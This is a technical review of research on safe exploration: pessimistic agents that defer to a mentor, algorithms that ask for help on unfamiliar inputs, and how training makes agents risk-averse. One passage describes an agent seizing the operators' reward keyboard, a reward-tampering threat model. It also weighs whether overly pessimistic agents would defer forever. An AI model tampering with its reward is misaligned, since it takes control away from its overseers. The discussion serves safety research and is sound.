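This result does not apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, because such an agent can stop exploring. In one example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to that time never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give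 a reward rises to 102/103. Another try would then lower the expected value to 0.46 or less, so the agent takes the first action from then on. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, but he thought it unlikely and never tested it.

A Bayes-optimal agent stops in time only if its prior gives enough weight to a danger it has not yet met. Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, much as parents supervise children until the children know which risks are serious. The more their agent, Mentee, expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to ask the mentor to take over. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward under its belief. They prove that Mentee eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that its probability of asking falls to zero.

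Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee's average score was higher than those of its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It asked for help on about 7% of steps. This setup favours the method because the mentor knows every danger but has no skill at the task, so the agent can learn what is safe and still has plenty of room to improve. When Mentee acts on its own, nothing prevents it from entering a trap if it wrongly expects a new action to be harmless.

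### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, added that protection by making the agent plan for the worst model it still finds plausible. The agent starts with a prior over a countable list of world-models. Each one predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history, so a model can include hidden states, traps and rules that change over time. The agent also has a prior over possible mentor policies. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so do values, which are discounted averages of future rewards. At each step, the agent does the following:

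1. It updates its probabilities for the world-models by Bayes' rule. It updates those for the mentor policies only from steps on which the mentor acted.
2. It ranks the world-models by probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a number $\beta$, such as 0.95. These models form the set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set:

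$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

4. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It hands over to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive number, or if its worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it follows $\pi^\beta$.

Suppose a robot in a chemical plant could open a valve that nobody has opened before, and it has three models of what would happen.

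| Model | Probability | Value if it opens the valve | Value if it leaves the valve shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output rises | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Output falls slightly | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The plant explodes and all reward stops | 0.08 | 0 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximises expected reward opens the valve, which is worth 0.74 on average. A pessimistic agent with $\beta$ = 0.6 also opens it, because the first model's weight alone exceeds 0.6. With $\beta$ = 0.9, the agent also considers the second model, so opening is worth 0.5 in the worst case and it leaves the valve shut. With $\beta$ = 0.95, it also considers the explosion, and the worst-case value of opening falls to 0.

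The agent's worst-case value with the valve shut is 0.6. If the mentor would earn 0.8 in the randomly drawn models, the agent asks for help whenever the random number is below the difference, 0.2. Cohen and Hutter suggest drawing this number uniformly between 0 and 2, which would give a 10% chance of asking. The agent asks more often when the mentor might know a much better plan, and it always asks when every available plan might end in disaster.

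The set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ changes as evidence comes in. If the mentor opens the valve and nothing explodes, the third model drops out of the set, and the agent can open the valve itself next time.

### What Cohen and Hutter proved

The first theorem, which concerns performance, assumes that the agent's lists include the true world and the mentor's actual policy. It also assumes that the agent's reward never falls below some positive minimum, so that a worst-case value of zero arises only finitely often. Then, with probability one, the agent's value eventually comes to at least that of the mentor, and its probability of asking falls to zero. This is because a false model either keeps losing probability or comes to predict the results of the agent's behaviour as well as the true model does, so in the long run even the most pessimistic model in the set is accurate about what the agent is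 doing. If the mentor could do better, the agent would keep asking and would learn how.

This does not limit the number of requests, because a probability of asking that fell as $1/t$ would still lead to infinitely many, at ever longer intervals. The theorem also gives no limit on how long the agent takes to catch up. Traps rule out general limits on regret, because an agent that knows nothing about its world may fall into a trap on its first move.

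The agent can also do better than its mentor. In a small example, one action gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0.5, and the mentor picks each half the time at random. The agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time however high $\beta$ is, so greater pessimism does not make it just imitate the mentor.

The second theorem concerns safety. Let $E$ be any event that has not happened yet, such as an explosion. Let $\mu_E$ be a copy of the true world-model in which everything is the same until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of this copy, then

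$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

The event can still happen for the first time if the mentor causes it. The designer doesn't need to define $E$ or even think of it. But the agent's list of models must contain $\mu_E$. Cohen and Hutter therefore assume that the list includes every model a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and that checking whether $E$ has happened fits within those limits.

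Until $E$ happens, the true model and its pessimistic copy make identical predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. The models outside the agent's set have a total probability below $1-\beta$, so the copy can leave the set only if its own probability falls below $1-\beta$. The copy's probability rises and falls with the true model's, so only a run of misleading evidence can push it that low. The chance that it ever falls to a given fraction of its starting value is at most that fraction, which gives the formula. As long as the copy stays in the set, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

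The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If the copy has a prior probability of one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires $\beta$ = 0.99999999. Letting the mentor control the agent for a long initial period helps, because it raises the probability of both the true model and its copy. But it does not change the copy's probability relative to the true model's, which is lower the more complicated the event is to describe. A designer who cannot describe the event cannot calculate this ratio, and so cannot tell how high $\beta$ must be.

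The theorem applies equally to harmful and beneficial events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing an unprecedented explosion may also avoid producing an unprecedented cure. The theorem covers only actions that cause the event immediately, so it does not directly cover lighting a long fuse. It can still be applied to that case by treating "the agent has made an explosion likely" as the event, but checking for this may take more computation than checking for an explosion.

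Cohen and Hutter also argue informally about agents that interfere with their own reward. Suppose operators type an agent's reward on a keyboard. The agent may have one model in which reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and another in which it depends on which keys someone presses. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set would value seizing the keyboard at no more than the reward the first model predicts, which is presumably low. Cohen and Hutter call for more rigour before anyone relies on this argument.

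### Shah's objection and Cohen's replies

Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2020), introduced the agent on the AI Alignment Forum, where the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether it would be useful. Shah thought people underrated the point that an AI system could avoid the worst outcomes just by not doing drastic things in new situations. But a method that uses no information about human values may not be able to rule out every catastrophe and still leave the agent free to act. If $\beta$ were high enough for safety, the agent might always defer to its mentor.

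Cohen had conceded much of this in the post, writing that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. A more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act, and might never greatly exceed human ability. Taken literally, the claim that the agent would "always defer" contradicts the first theorem, because the probability of asking falls to zero for every $\beta$ below 1. But the theorem sets no time limit, so the agent could defer for longer than anyone would be willing to run it. Experiments also give some reason for concern. According to Cohen and Hutter, Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that learning by the worst possible return did more harm than good.

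Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with $\beta$ = 0.99 would have an advantage over a human mentor without much risk. It should act on any pattern that the evidence makes more than 99% likely to be real, and they think people very often overlook such patterns. At $\beta$ = 0.99999999 there would be far fewer patterns to exploit, so the argument is weakest at the levels of pessimism that the safety theorem may require.

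Neither theorem comes with a practical algorithm, since nobody can compute a posterior over all the programs on such a list. In a later essay, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposes replacing the list with a second learner, the adversary. The adversary trains a world-model to make the agent's rewards as low as possible while still predicting the recorded observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this world-model, and allowing the model to predict less accurately makes the agent more pessimistic. Cohen argues that because the agent can try new actions inside the model, those actions are no longer new to it in the real world.

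Cohen also answers the worry that such an agent could never act. If the adversary can invent a plausible disaster for every action, the designer can add records of actions that turned out well, which the adversary's model then has to match. The designer can also limit pessimism to chosen questions. An agent with examples of truths and lies could assume the worst about whether it is lying, while remaining risk-neutral about other questions, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. If the agent still ends up too cautious to be useful, Cohen considers that a mild failure.

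Limiting pessimism to chosen questions would probably make the agent more useful, but it gives up some of the 2020 theorem's coverage of failures that nobody thought of. A designer who limits pessimism to lying has to think of lying first and collect examples of it. The protection also works only if the adversary finds the harmful model. The original agent has $\mu_E$ on its list by assumption, but a trained adversary may settle on a model that is only mildly unpleasant. The essay gives no experiments showing how often this happens.

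The same idea works for imitation. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) describes a learner that copies a demonstrator without ever starting over. The thesis proves that if an event is unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts, there is a limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead.

### When chances of survival multiply

Cohen and Hutter's guarantees need a correct prior and unlimited computing power. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without world-models altogether. At each step their agent sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ of action $y_t$ on input $x_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting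 through the whole run is therefore a product, and the agent's regret after $T$ steps is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The usual aim in online learning, where an agent learns while its results already count, is for the average loss per step to go to zero. With products, a tiny average loss can be fatal. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret over the whole run to go to zero as the planned length $T$ grows. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero.

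The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. All it can learn from is what the mentor does. To make that useful, Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization: using the mentor's action for one input on a similar input costs little. For inputs $x$ and $x'$ and some constant $L$,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

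This condition is not enough by itself. They prove that if the mentor can follow any policy that meets it, any agent whose share of requests for help goes to zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly does not survive while the mentor is certain to.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and chooses the safe action for each by tossing a coin. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, $L = 1$ and at most 1,000 requests for help, at least 9,000 sections never get a request, and the agent can only guess in those. It will be wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each error adds on average only 1 in 40,000 to the risk, but together they reduce the chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000. The number of sections has to lie between the number of requests and the number of steps. With fewer sections, the agent could ask about all of them,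 and with many more, each mistake would add too little risk to matter.

### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

The agent can succeed if it knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. Learning theorists have two standard measures of how complex such a class is. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the inputs can force on the best possible learner. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of inputs that the policies in the class can label in every possible way.

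Suppose the mentor brakes whenever the car ahead is closer than some fixed distance, which the agent doesn't know. The class of such rules has a VC dimension of 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite because an opponent can always pick a distance between the longest at which the mentor braked and the shortest at which the mentor kept going. If the distances instead come from a distribution that isn't too concentrated anywhere, few of them fall in that gap as it shrinks. Plaut and colleagues therefore require either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and inputs that are spread out in this way.

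The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in an approximation of the policy class. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. On the other steps, it draws a policy according to the weights and finds the action that policy would take. Before acting, it searches its record of past requests for a similar input on which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none within a certain distance, it asks the mentor.

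The weights limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits how much each disagreement can reduce the payoff. For one-dimensional inputs, the total regret falls roughly as $T^{-1/3}$ and the number of requests for help grows roughly as $T^{5/6}$. The same run satisfies the regret limit for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, because the payoffs never affect what the agent does.

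The theorem depends heavily on local generalization. Plaut and colleagues show that without it the problem is impossible, even with a finite VC dimension and spread-out inputs, because a single disagreement could be fatal. The condition can fail in practice. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, a spot of 3.1 mm is not similar to one of 3 mm in the sense the theorem needs. The agent needs a measure of distance under which these two spots are far apart.

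### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe does not need to accomplish anything. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the approach to MDPs in which actions earn reward and can have permanent effects. In their example, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, so an agent without prior knowledge or help cannot guarantee a good result.

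They measure regret by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state, letting each act separately for $T$ steps, and comparing their total rewards. This is stricter than Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem, which compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from wherever the agent is. An agent that has fallen into a trap can satisfy that theorem, because the mentor could do no better from inside the trap. Cohen and Hutter address traps in a separate safety theorem.

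The proof builds the algorithm in three stages:

1. Start with a standard learner that makes few mistakes when it sees the right answer after every step. Show it the answer on only $k$ of the $T$ steps, chosen at random. Its expected number of mistakes grows by a factor of at most about $T/k$.
2. Add the distance check with threshold $\varepsilon$. Each remaining disagreement with the mentor now adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk.
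3. Apply the same algorithm to the MDP. Its regret is at most $T+1$ times its total regret in the catastrophe problem.

The third stage works because a permanent effect is a change in which states come next. If the agent's actions lead to nearly the same next states as the mentor's would, the two are unlikely to end up in very different places. Plaut and colleagues treat each step's difference in next-state probabilities as a risk of catastrophe. The sum of these risks limits how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's, and being in worse states lowers the reward by at most one unit per step. The argument works only if the algorithm avoids every catastrophe of this kind, because avoiding one particular disaster would not ensure a high reward.

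For a run of 100 million steps and a one-dimensional state, their settings give a million random requests and a threshold of 0.0001. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the agent disagrees with the mentor about 100 times and adds about 1% to the total risk. It asks on about 1% of steps and loses at most about 0.01 reward per step compared with the mentor.

These figures get worse quickly as the state gains dimensions. In $n$ dimensions, both the share of steps on which the agent asks for help and the average regret fall only as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. With ten dimensions, the same agent would ask on about 43% of steps, and cutting that share to a tenth would take $10^{22}$ times as many steps. The agent has to ask about every region of the state space it visits, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the dimension. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as only barely sublinear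 for large $n$. They suggest that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of requests.

### What the two approaches assume

| | Pessimistic agent | Asking when a state is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor's skill | May be suboptimal | May be suboptimal |
| Mentor's policy | On a countable list of policies | In a known class of finite dimension |
| World | The true model is on the agent's list | Any MDP in which the mentor's actions carry over to similar states |
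| What the agent sees | Observations, possibly of a hidden state, and rewards | The full state, but not the rewards |
| Time needed | No limit given | Explicit rates |
| Main practical obstacle | Computing the posterior | Judging which states are similar |

Both approaches depend partly on the mentor for safety. Matching the mentor gives no protection if the mentor would eventually cause a disaster. But the mentor only has to act safely, which may be easier than supervising an agent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who would never stumble on a complicated sequence of dangerous actions might still fail to recognise one when an agent attempts it. An agent that avoids unprecedented events would not attempt such a sequence, so the mentor would not need to recognise it.

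The agent may also do no better than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only from the mentor's choices, so it cannot discover that another action yields more reward. The pessimistic agent sees rewards and can improve on its mentor, but no theorem establishes by how much. Vanessa Kosoy obtained a stronger result in 2019 for an agent with a finite number of states and hypotheses. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, that agent approaches the best possible reward, even when the mentor rarely achieves it.

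Of the two approaches, only Cohen and Hutter's allows for hidden states. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state, and their distance check depends on this. Suppose a rotten bridge looks the same as a sound one. If the mentor has crossed the sound bridge, the rotten one looks familiar, and the agent crosses it without asking. Using the whole history as the state would help in principle, but it would add many dimensions, and the number of requests for help grows with each one.

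Even the pessimistic agent treats the mentor's policy as a function of the history the agent itself has recorded. But a human mentor may act on things the agent's sensors miss, such as a crack on the underside of a bridge. The agent would then see the mentor cross some bridges and avoid others for no visible reason. It could learn how often the mentor crosses, but not which bridges are safe.

Asking for help also requires a mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without one might learn caution from bad experiences that stop short of catastrophe, as people become more careful with food after serious food poisoning. Their model cannot represent this because its agent does not learn from the results of its own actions.

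## How training makes agents cautious or risk-neutral

An agent that learns from the results of its own actions can become cautious even if nobody designed it to. This happens with epsilon-greedy, one of the simplest learning algorithms, which records the average payoff of each action so far. It usually takes the action with the highest average, but on a small share $\varepsilon$ of steps it picks an action at random.

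### Caution from unlucky samples

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payoff of 0 and a bet that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both are worth 0 on average, so a risk-neutral agent has no preference between them. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proves that the probability of an epsilon-greedy agent choosing the sure payoff nevertheless approaches one.

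The agent prefers the bet whenever its total winnings from betting are above zero. It then bets on almost every step, so the total keeps moving and may soon fall. Once the total is below zero, the agent bets only when it explores, and the total hardly changes. Without exploration, an agent that started out betting would stop for good the first time its total fell below zero. Only about 8% of such agents would still be betting after 100 bets, and all of them would eventually stop.

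Exploration lets the agent recover from bad luck, but not often enough. Every bet is fair, so the total must average zero over many runs. Runs with a positive total keep betting and spread out to large sums, while runs with a negative total stay close to zero. It takes only a few large positive totals to balance many small negative ones. If the agent explored on a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of steps, the long-run chance of a positive total would be about

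$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}+\sqrt{1-\varepsilon/2}}$$

which is 9% for $\varepsilon$ = 0.02 and 1% for $\varepsilon$ = 0.0002.

In the theorem, $\varepsilon$ shrinks over time. The proof uses the last time the total crossed zero, which lies further in the past as the run goes on. If the total has stayed positive since then, the agent has made a long series of bets without falling below zero, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ bets. Staying negative for that long is not similarly unlikely, because the agent makes hardly any bets while the total is negative.

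The theorem requires the exploration rate to fall to zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring. The sure action must be at least as good on average as every other action, and the other payoffs must have continuous, symmetric distributions. (A bet on +1 or −1 is not continuous, but Haupt and Narayanan note that their proof covers it too.) In simulations, the agent was also cautious with asymmetric payoffs. When every action was noisy, it favoured the least noisy one but did not choose it exclusively.

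If the risky action is better on average, the agent eventually prefers it, but this can take a very long time. In one simulation, the agent stayed cautious for a long period even though the risky action had an average reward 0.1 higher. The exploration rate at step $t$ was $1/t$, so the agent would explore only about 14 times in its first million steps.

Haupt and Narayanan worry about uses such as lending, where an algorithm may come to reject a group of borrowers whose repayment records vary more, even if its members repay just as much on average. *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026) extends the argument to recommendation systems, which learn from noisy signals of how well an offer suits a customer. Both the average of those signals and the amount of noise in them affect what the systems recommend.

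The caution comes from the learning rule, because the agent's current estimates determine what data it collects next. Neither the objective nor the payoffs favour the sure action. Turn-off in cautious controllers has a similar cause, but those controllers are designed to account for uncertainty and epsilon-greedy is not.

### Two ways to restore neutrality

The first correction in Haupt and Narayanan's paper divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that action, so payoffs from unlikely actions get more weight. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.02, an agent whose total is negative bets with probability 0.01, so each of those bets counts ten times as much. The agent makes about a hundredth as many bets as one whose total is positive, but variance depends on the square of a bet's size, so the total now spreads equally fast on both sides of zero. In the long run,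 the total is positive half the time.

This works only in narrow conditions. The proof covers two actions that both average zero, one of which always has a payoff of zero, and an exploration rate that falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. In a simulation, adding a third, worse action made the agent no longer risk-neutral. Dividing by the probability itself, the standard way to make an estimate unbiased, overcorrected and made the agent risk-seeking. Unbiased payoff estimates therefore do not guarantee risk-neutral choices.

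The second correction adds a bonus to the average payoff $\hat\mu_a$ of each action:

$$\hat\mu_a + \rho\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a}}$$

where $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$. The bonus of a neglected action grows until the agent tries it again, so a few bad draws no longer end the sampling. If $\rho$ is large enough, the agent is neutral between any number of equally good actions. With $\rho$ = 0.02 in a simulation, the bonus was too small to remove the caution.

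### The hot stove effect

The same mechanism was already familiar from research on people and organisations. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, explored the possibility that learning from experience produces risk aversion, which observers usually attribute to a person's character or an organisation's culture. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove lid and from then on avoided cold ones too.

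A learner can come to undervalue an action just by sampling it less after bad results, without giving it up completely, as Denrell (2024) showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In one example, payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each learner samples twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two averaged above zero but only one more if they averaged below. The learners' final estimates have a mean of −0.14, and 59% of them are below zero. The estimates are biased downward because ten more samples bring a first average of +1 down to an expected 1/6, while one more sample brings a first average of −1 up only to an expected −2/3. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation, so learners undervalue noisier options more.

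Bayesian learners, who account for sample size, are unbiased on average. But if payoffs and the prior are both normal and the learners sample more after good results, more than half of them end up with an estimate below the prior mean, while a minority with high estimates balances the rest. So most learners can become too pessimistic about an option they have sampled only a little, even if they update correctly.

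As evidence that this happens in people, Denrell cites laboratory experiments on risk-taking, field data on company executives, and research on why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who distrusts strangers rarely deals with them, so they rarely find out that the strangers would have been honest.

### Training over many tasks

Epsilon-greedy does not account for how many samples each average is based on. A network with memory can learn to do so if it trains on many short tasks instead of one long one. This is called memory-based meta-training. Each run starts with a new task drawn at random, such as a two-armed bandit whose payoff probabilities are not given to the network. The network's memory starts empty in every run, and training adjusts its weights to raise its average score over all runs.

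Such training leads to Bayesian behaviour without anyone programming Bayes' rule. Suppose in each run the network must predict the tosses of a new coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Among runs that begin with two heads and one tail, 60% have a head next. A network that gets the best average score must therefore predict a 60% chance of heads at that point, which is what a Bayesian with a uniform prior would predict.

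Pedro Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that a policy's average return over randomly drawn tasks estimates its expected return under a prior that matches the training tasks, so the policy with the highest average is Bayes-optimal for that prior. The resulting agent is risk-neutral because only the average return affects its training, and ambiguity-neutral because it treats every unknown as a draw from the distribution it trained on.

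Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on 14 tasks whose Bayes-optimal solutions they could calculate. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin task, and four were two-armed bandits. Each run lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten recurrent networks for each task. The networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agent, and networks with different starting weights converged to the same behaviour.

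Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the networks kept something like a belief. They trained another network to translate each network's memory into what a Bayesian agent would store, such as the number of heads and tails so far. When they gave these translated memories to the Bayesian agent, its outputs closely matched the original network's. Translating the Bayesian agent's memory into the network's was less accurate, probably because the networks also stored irrelevant details such as the order of the tosses. In the bandit tasks, the memories of untrained networks could often be translated about as well as those of trained ones, since a large random network also keeps a record of its inputs. The matching outputs are therefore better evidence of a belief than the translation alone.

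All of this assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training finds it. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the memory with a short window of recent steps, performance fell sharply. The tasks were also small and had known solutions. Researchers still rely on the result. For example, *Position* (2026), which argues that systems coordinating several AI agents should be consistent with Bayes' rule, cites it as evidence that Bayesian behaviour can arise without an explicit belief over models.

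Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) found that training can fall systematically short of the Bayesian solution. In *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, they trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict sequences of symbols. Each sequence came from one of about 12,000 hidden processes, and the researchers could calculate the exact Bayesian prediction at every step. The transformers' predictions matched it on the first symbols, departed from it over the next few, when many processes still fitted the evidence, and then approached it again. Larger transformers departed less, but the gap remained at all four sizes. Putting more short sequences in the training data did not help significantly.

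The uncertainty early in a sequence, which Gagnon and colleagues call ambiguity, is epistemic because the correct probabilities exist and the model just has little evidence about them. They also tried sampling several candidate processes and averaging the predictions made under each, which helped small models but made the largest one slightly worse. The models only made predictions, so their errors could make an agent either too careful or too bold. The errors suggest that a trained agent may be furthest from Bayes-optimal when it has little evidence about its situation.

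### Building risk aversion into the learning rule

A designer who wants a risk-averse agent can change how the agent learns from surprises. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a small modification to a standard rule. If $v$ is the agent's current estimate of a value and $\delta$ is the difference between what it receives and what it expected, the new rule is

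$$v \leftarrow v + 2\alpha\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\delta}}\,\delta$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. With $\beta$ = 0 this is the ordinary rule. With $\beta$ = −1, a disappointment of size 1 has a weight of 1.46 and an equally large pleasant surprise has a weight of only 0.54, so the estimate settles below the average. If payoffs are normally distributed, it settles at the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, which is the value given by the exponential criterion. For other distributions the match is not exact.

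In one test, agents had 25 steps to reach a reward of 1 and lost a point for every step spent in water. A wind pushed them in a random direction half the time. Agents with a more negative $\beta$ kept further from the water. The most risk-averse agent spent the least time in the water, but it took the longest route and sometimes ran out of time, so the risk-neutral agent had the highest average return.

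Delétang and colleagues then combined the rule with meta-training on two-armed bandits. One arm paid a fixed amount and the other a noisy amount, and the agent had 20 rounds to learn about them. In the last round, agents with a lower $\beta$ generally needed a higher average from the noisy arm before they chose it. But the agent with $\beta$ = 0, which should have been indifferent between arms with equal averages, slightly favoured the fixed one. Delétang and colleagues believe noisy exploration during training caused this preference, though they report no test of this.

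The hot stove effect may also explain the agent's slight caution. An agent that knows the fixed payoff and switches to that arm learns nothing more about the noisy arm, so it has no reason to go back, while an agent that stays with the noisy arm may still leave it later. Even a Bayes-optimal agent could therefore choose the fixed arm more than half the time in the last round when the averages are equal. If so, the caution need not be a flaw in the agent's training, and indifference is the wrong standard for agents that have to learn the payoffs by trying the arms.

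### Training in a world that turns against the agent

Grau-Moya and colleagues left the learning rule unchanged in 2022 and altered the agent's training experience instead. During training, the environment took account of the agent's own value estimates. If $T$ gives the true probabilities of the next state $x'$ and $V$ is the agent's estimate of its value, the environment used

$$\rho(x' \mid x,a) \propto T(x' \mid x,a)\,e^{\beta V(x')}$$

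A negative $\beta$ makes outcomes that the agent considers bad more likely, as if an opponent had anticipated its choice and worked against it, while a positive $\beta$ makes good outcomes more likely. Certain outcomes stay certain, so the distortion affects only risky actions. For small $\beta$, the agent learns to value an action at approximately its mean plus $\beta$ times its variance.

The tests used urns of ten marbles, with payoffs of +1 for green, −1 for red and 0 for white. If the environment applied the formula exactly, an agent would learn the following values.

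| Urn | Average payoff | Learned value, $\beta$ = −1 | Learned value, $\beta$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 white | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 green, 1 red, 8 white | 0 | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| 5 green, 5 red | 0 | −0.76 | 0.76 |
| 8 green, 2 red | 0.6 | −0.30 | 0.93 |
| 2 green, 8 red | −0.6 | −0.93 | 0.30 |

At $\beta$ = −1, the agent would choose an urn that pays nothing over one that pays 0.6 on average. The opponent behind the exponential criterion distorts probabilities in the same way, but that criterion also adds the opponent's penalty to the agent's value. With the same $\beta$, the urn with five green and five red marbles would be worth −0.43 under the exponential criterion and −0.76 to an agent trained this way, so this training produces more caution.

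In the first experiment, the agent saw the contents of two urns and chose one. During training, one urn held marbles of a single colour and the other a random mixture. The environment approximated the formula by drawing ten candidate marbles and choosing among them. Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested five separately trained agents for each $\beta$, offering them a choice between an all-white urn and each of the 66 possible mixtures. Agents trained with $\beta$ = −1 chose the white urn most of the time. With a higher $\beta$, agents chose the mixture more often, especially when its payoff varied a lot. At $\beta$ = 0 they were close to neutral but not exactly neutral, and Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest this may be due to noise in the training procedure or the known tendency of such methods to overestimate values.

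In the second experiment, the agents could not see inside the urns and learned about them by drawing 20 marbles, one at a time. Agents with $\beta$ at or below zero always drew first from the single-colour urn. One marble revealed that urn's entire contents, so this was the quickest way to learn as well as an apparently cautious choice. Their choices settled after about eight draws, and again a lower $\beta$ meant fewer draws from the mixed urn.

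These agents maximised only average reward, and in training the cautious choice earned the highest average. Their caution amounted to risk aversion only in the test, where the urns were fair. It came from the training data, which the designer had shaped by choosing $\beta$. An agent could learn the same caution without anyone intending it if its training environment included people or programs that exploited its risky choices.

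### Learning from disagreement

For ambiguity, the agent also needed a way to notice that something was unfamiliar. Grau-Moya and colleagues used an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same tasks. The networks learn similar values for familiar urns but have no common basis for judging marbles they have never seen. The training had two stages:

1. Train 20 networks on urns with white, green and red marbles.
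2. Keep those networks fixed and train one more, the top policy, on urns that may also contain blue marbles. The top policy does not see the urns. For each urn it receives only the mean and standard deviation of the 20 networks' value estimates.

The test urns contained yellow marbles, which were new to all the networks. The more yellow marbles an urn held, the more the 20 networks disagreed about it. The top policy could not distinguish yellow marbles from blue ones, so it responded to disagreement as it had learned to in training. If blue marbles had given a reward of −1, it chose the white urn more often as the number of yellow marbles in the other urn increased. If blue marbles had given a reward of +1 or +2, it chose the urn with yellow marbles more often. The pattern was the same when the agents had to discover the urns' contents over 20 draws.

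Keeping the marbles hidden from the top policy was important because a top policy that saw the colours could learn that blue is bad and ignore the ensemble. It would then have no useful response to yellow.

The last experiment placed the marbles in a room where the agent could move around and see two squares in each direction. It had 80 steps to pick up green marbles and avoid red ones. The top policy again trained with blue marbles, which were good for some agents and bad for others, and was then tested with grey marbles that no network had seen. Over 200 random layouts, agents trained with good blue marbles picked up more grey ones than agents trained with bad blue marbles. The cautious agents also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because avoiding both red and grey ones made it harder to reach every green one. In this version, the top policy received all 20 estimates and treated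 both disagreement among them and unusual average values as signs of unfamiliarity.

The cautious and bold agents had the same objective and learning rule, and only the payoff of the blue marbles differed. How an agent responded to anything unfamiliar therefore depended on its data, but the designer had to supply the ensemble that determined what counted as unfamiliar.

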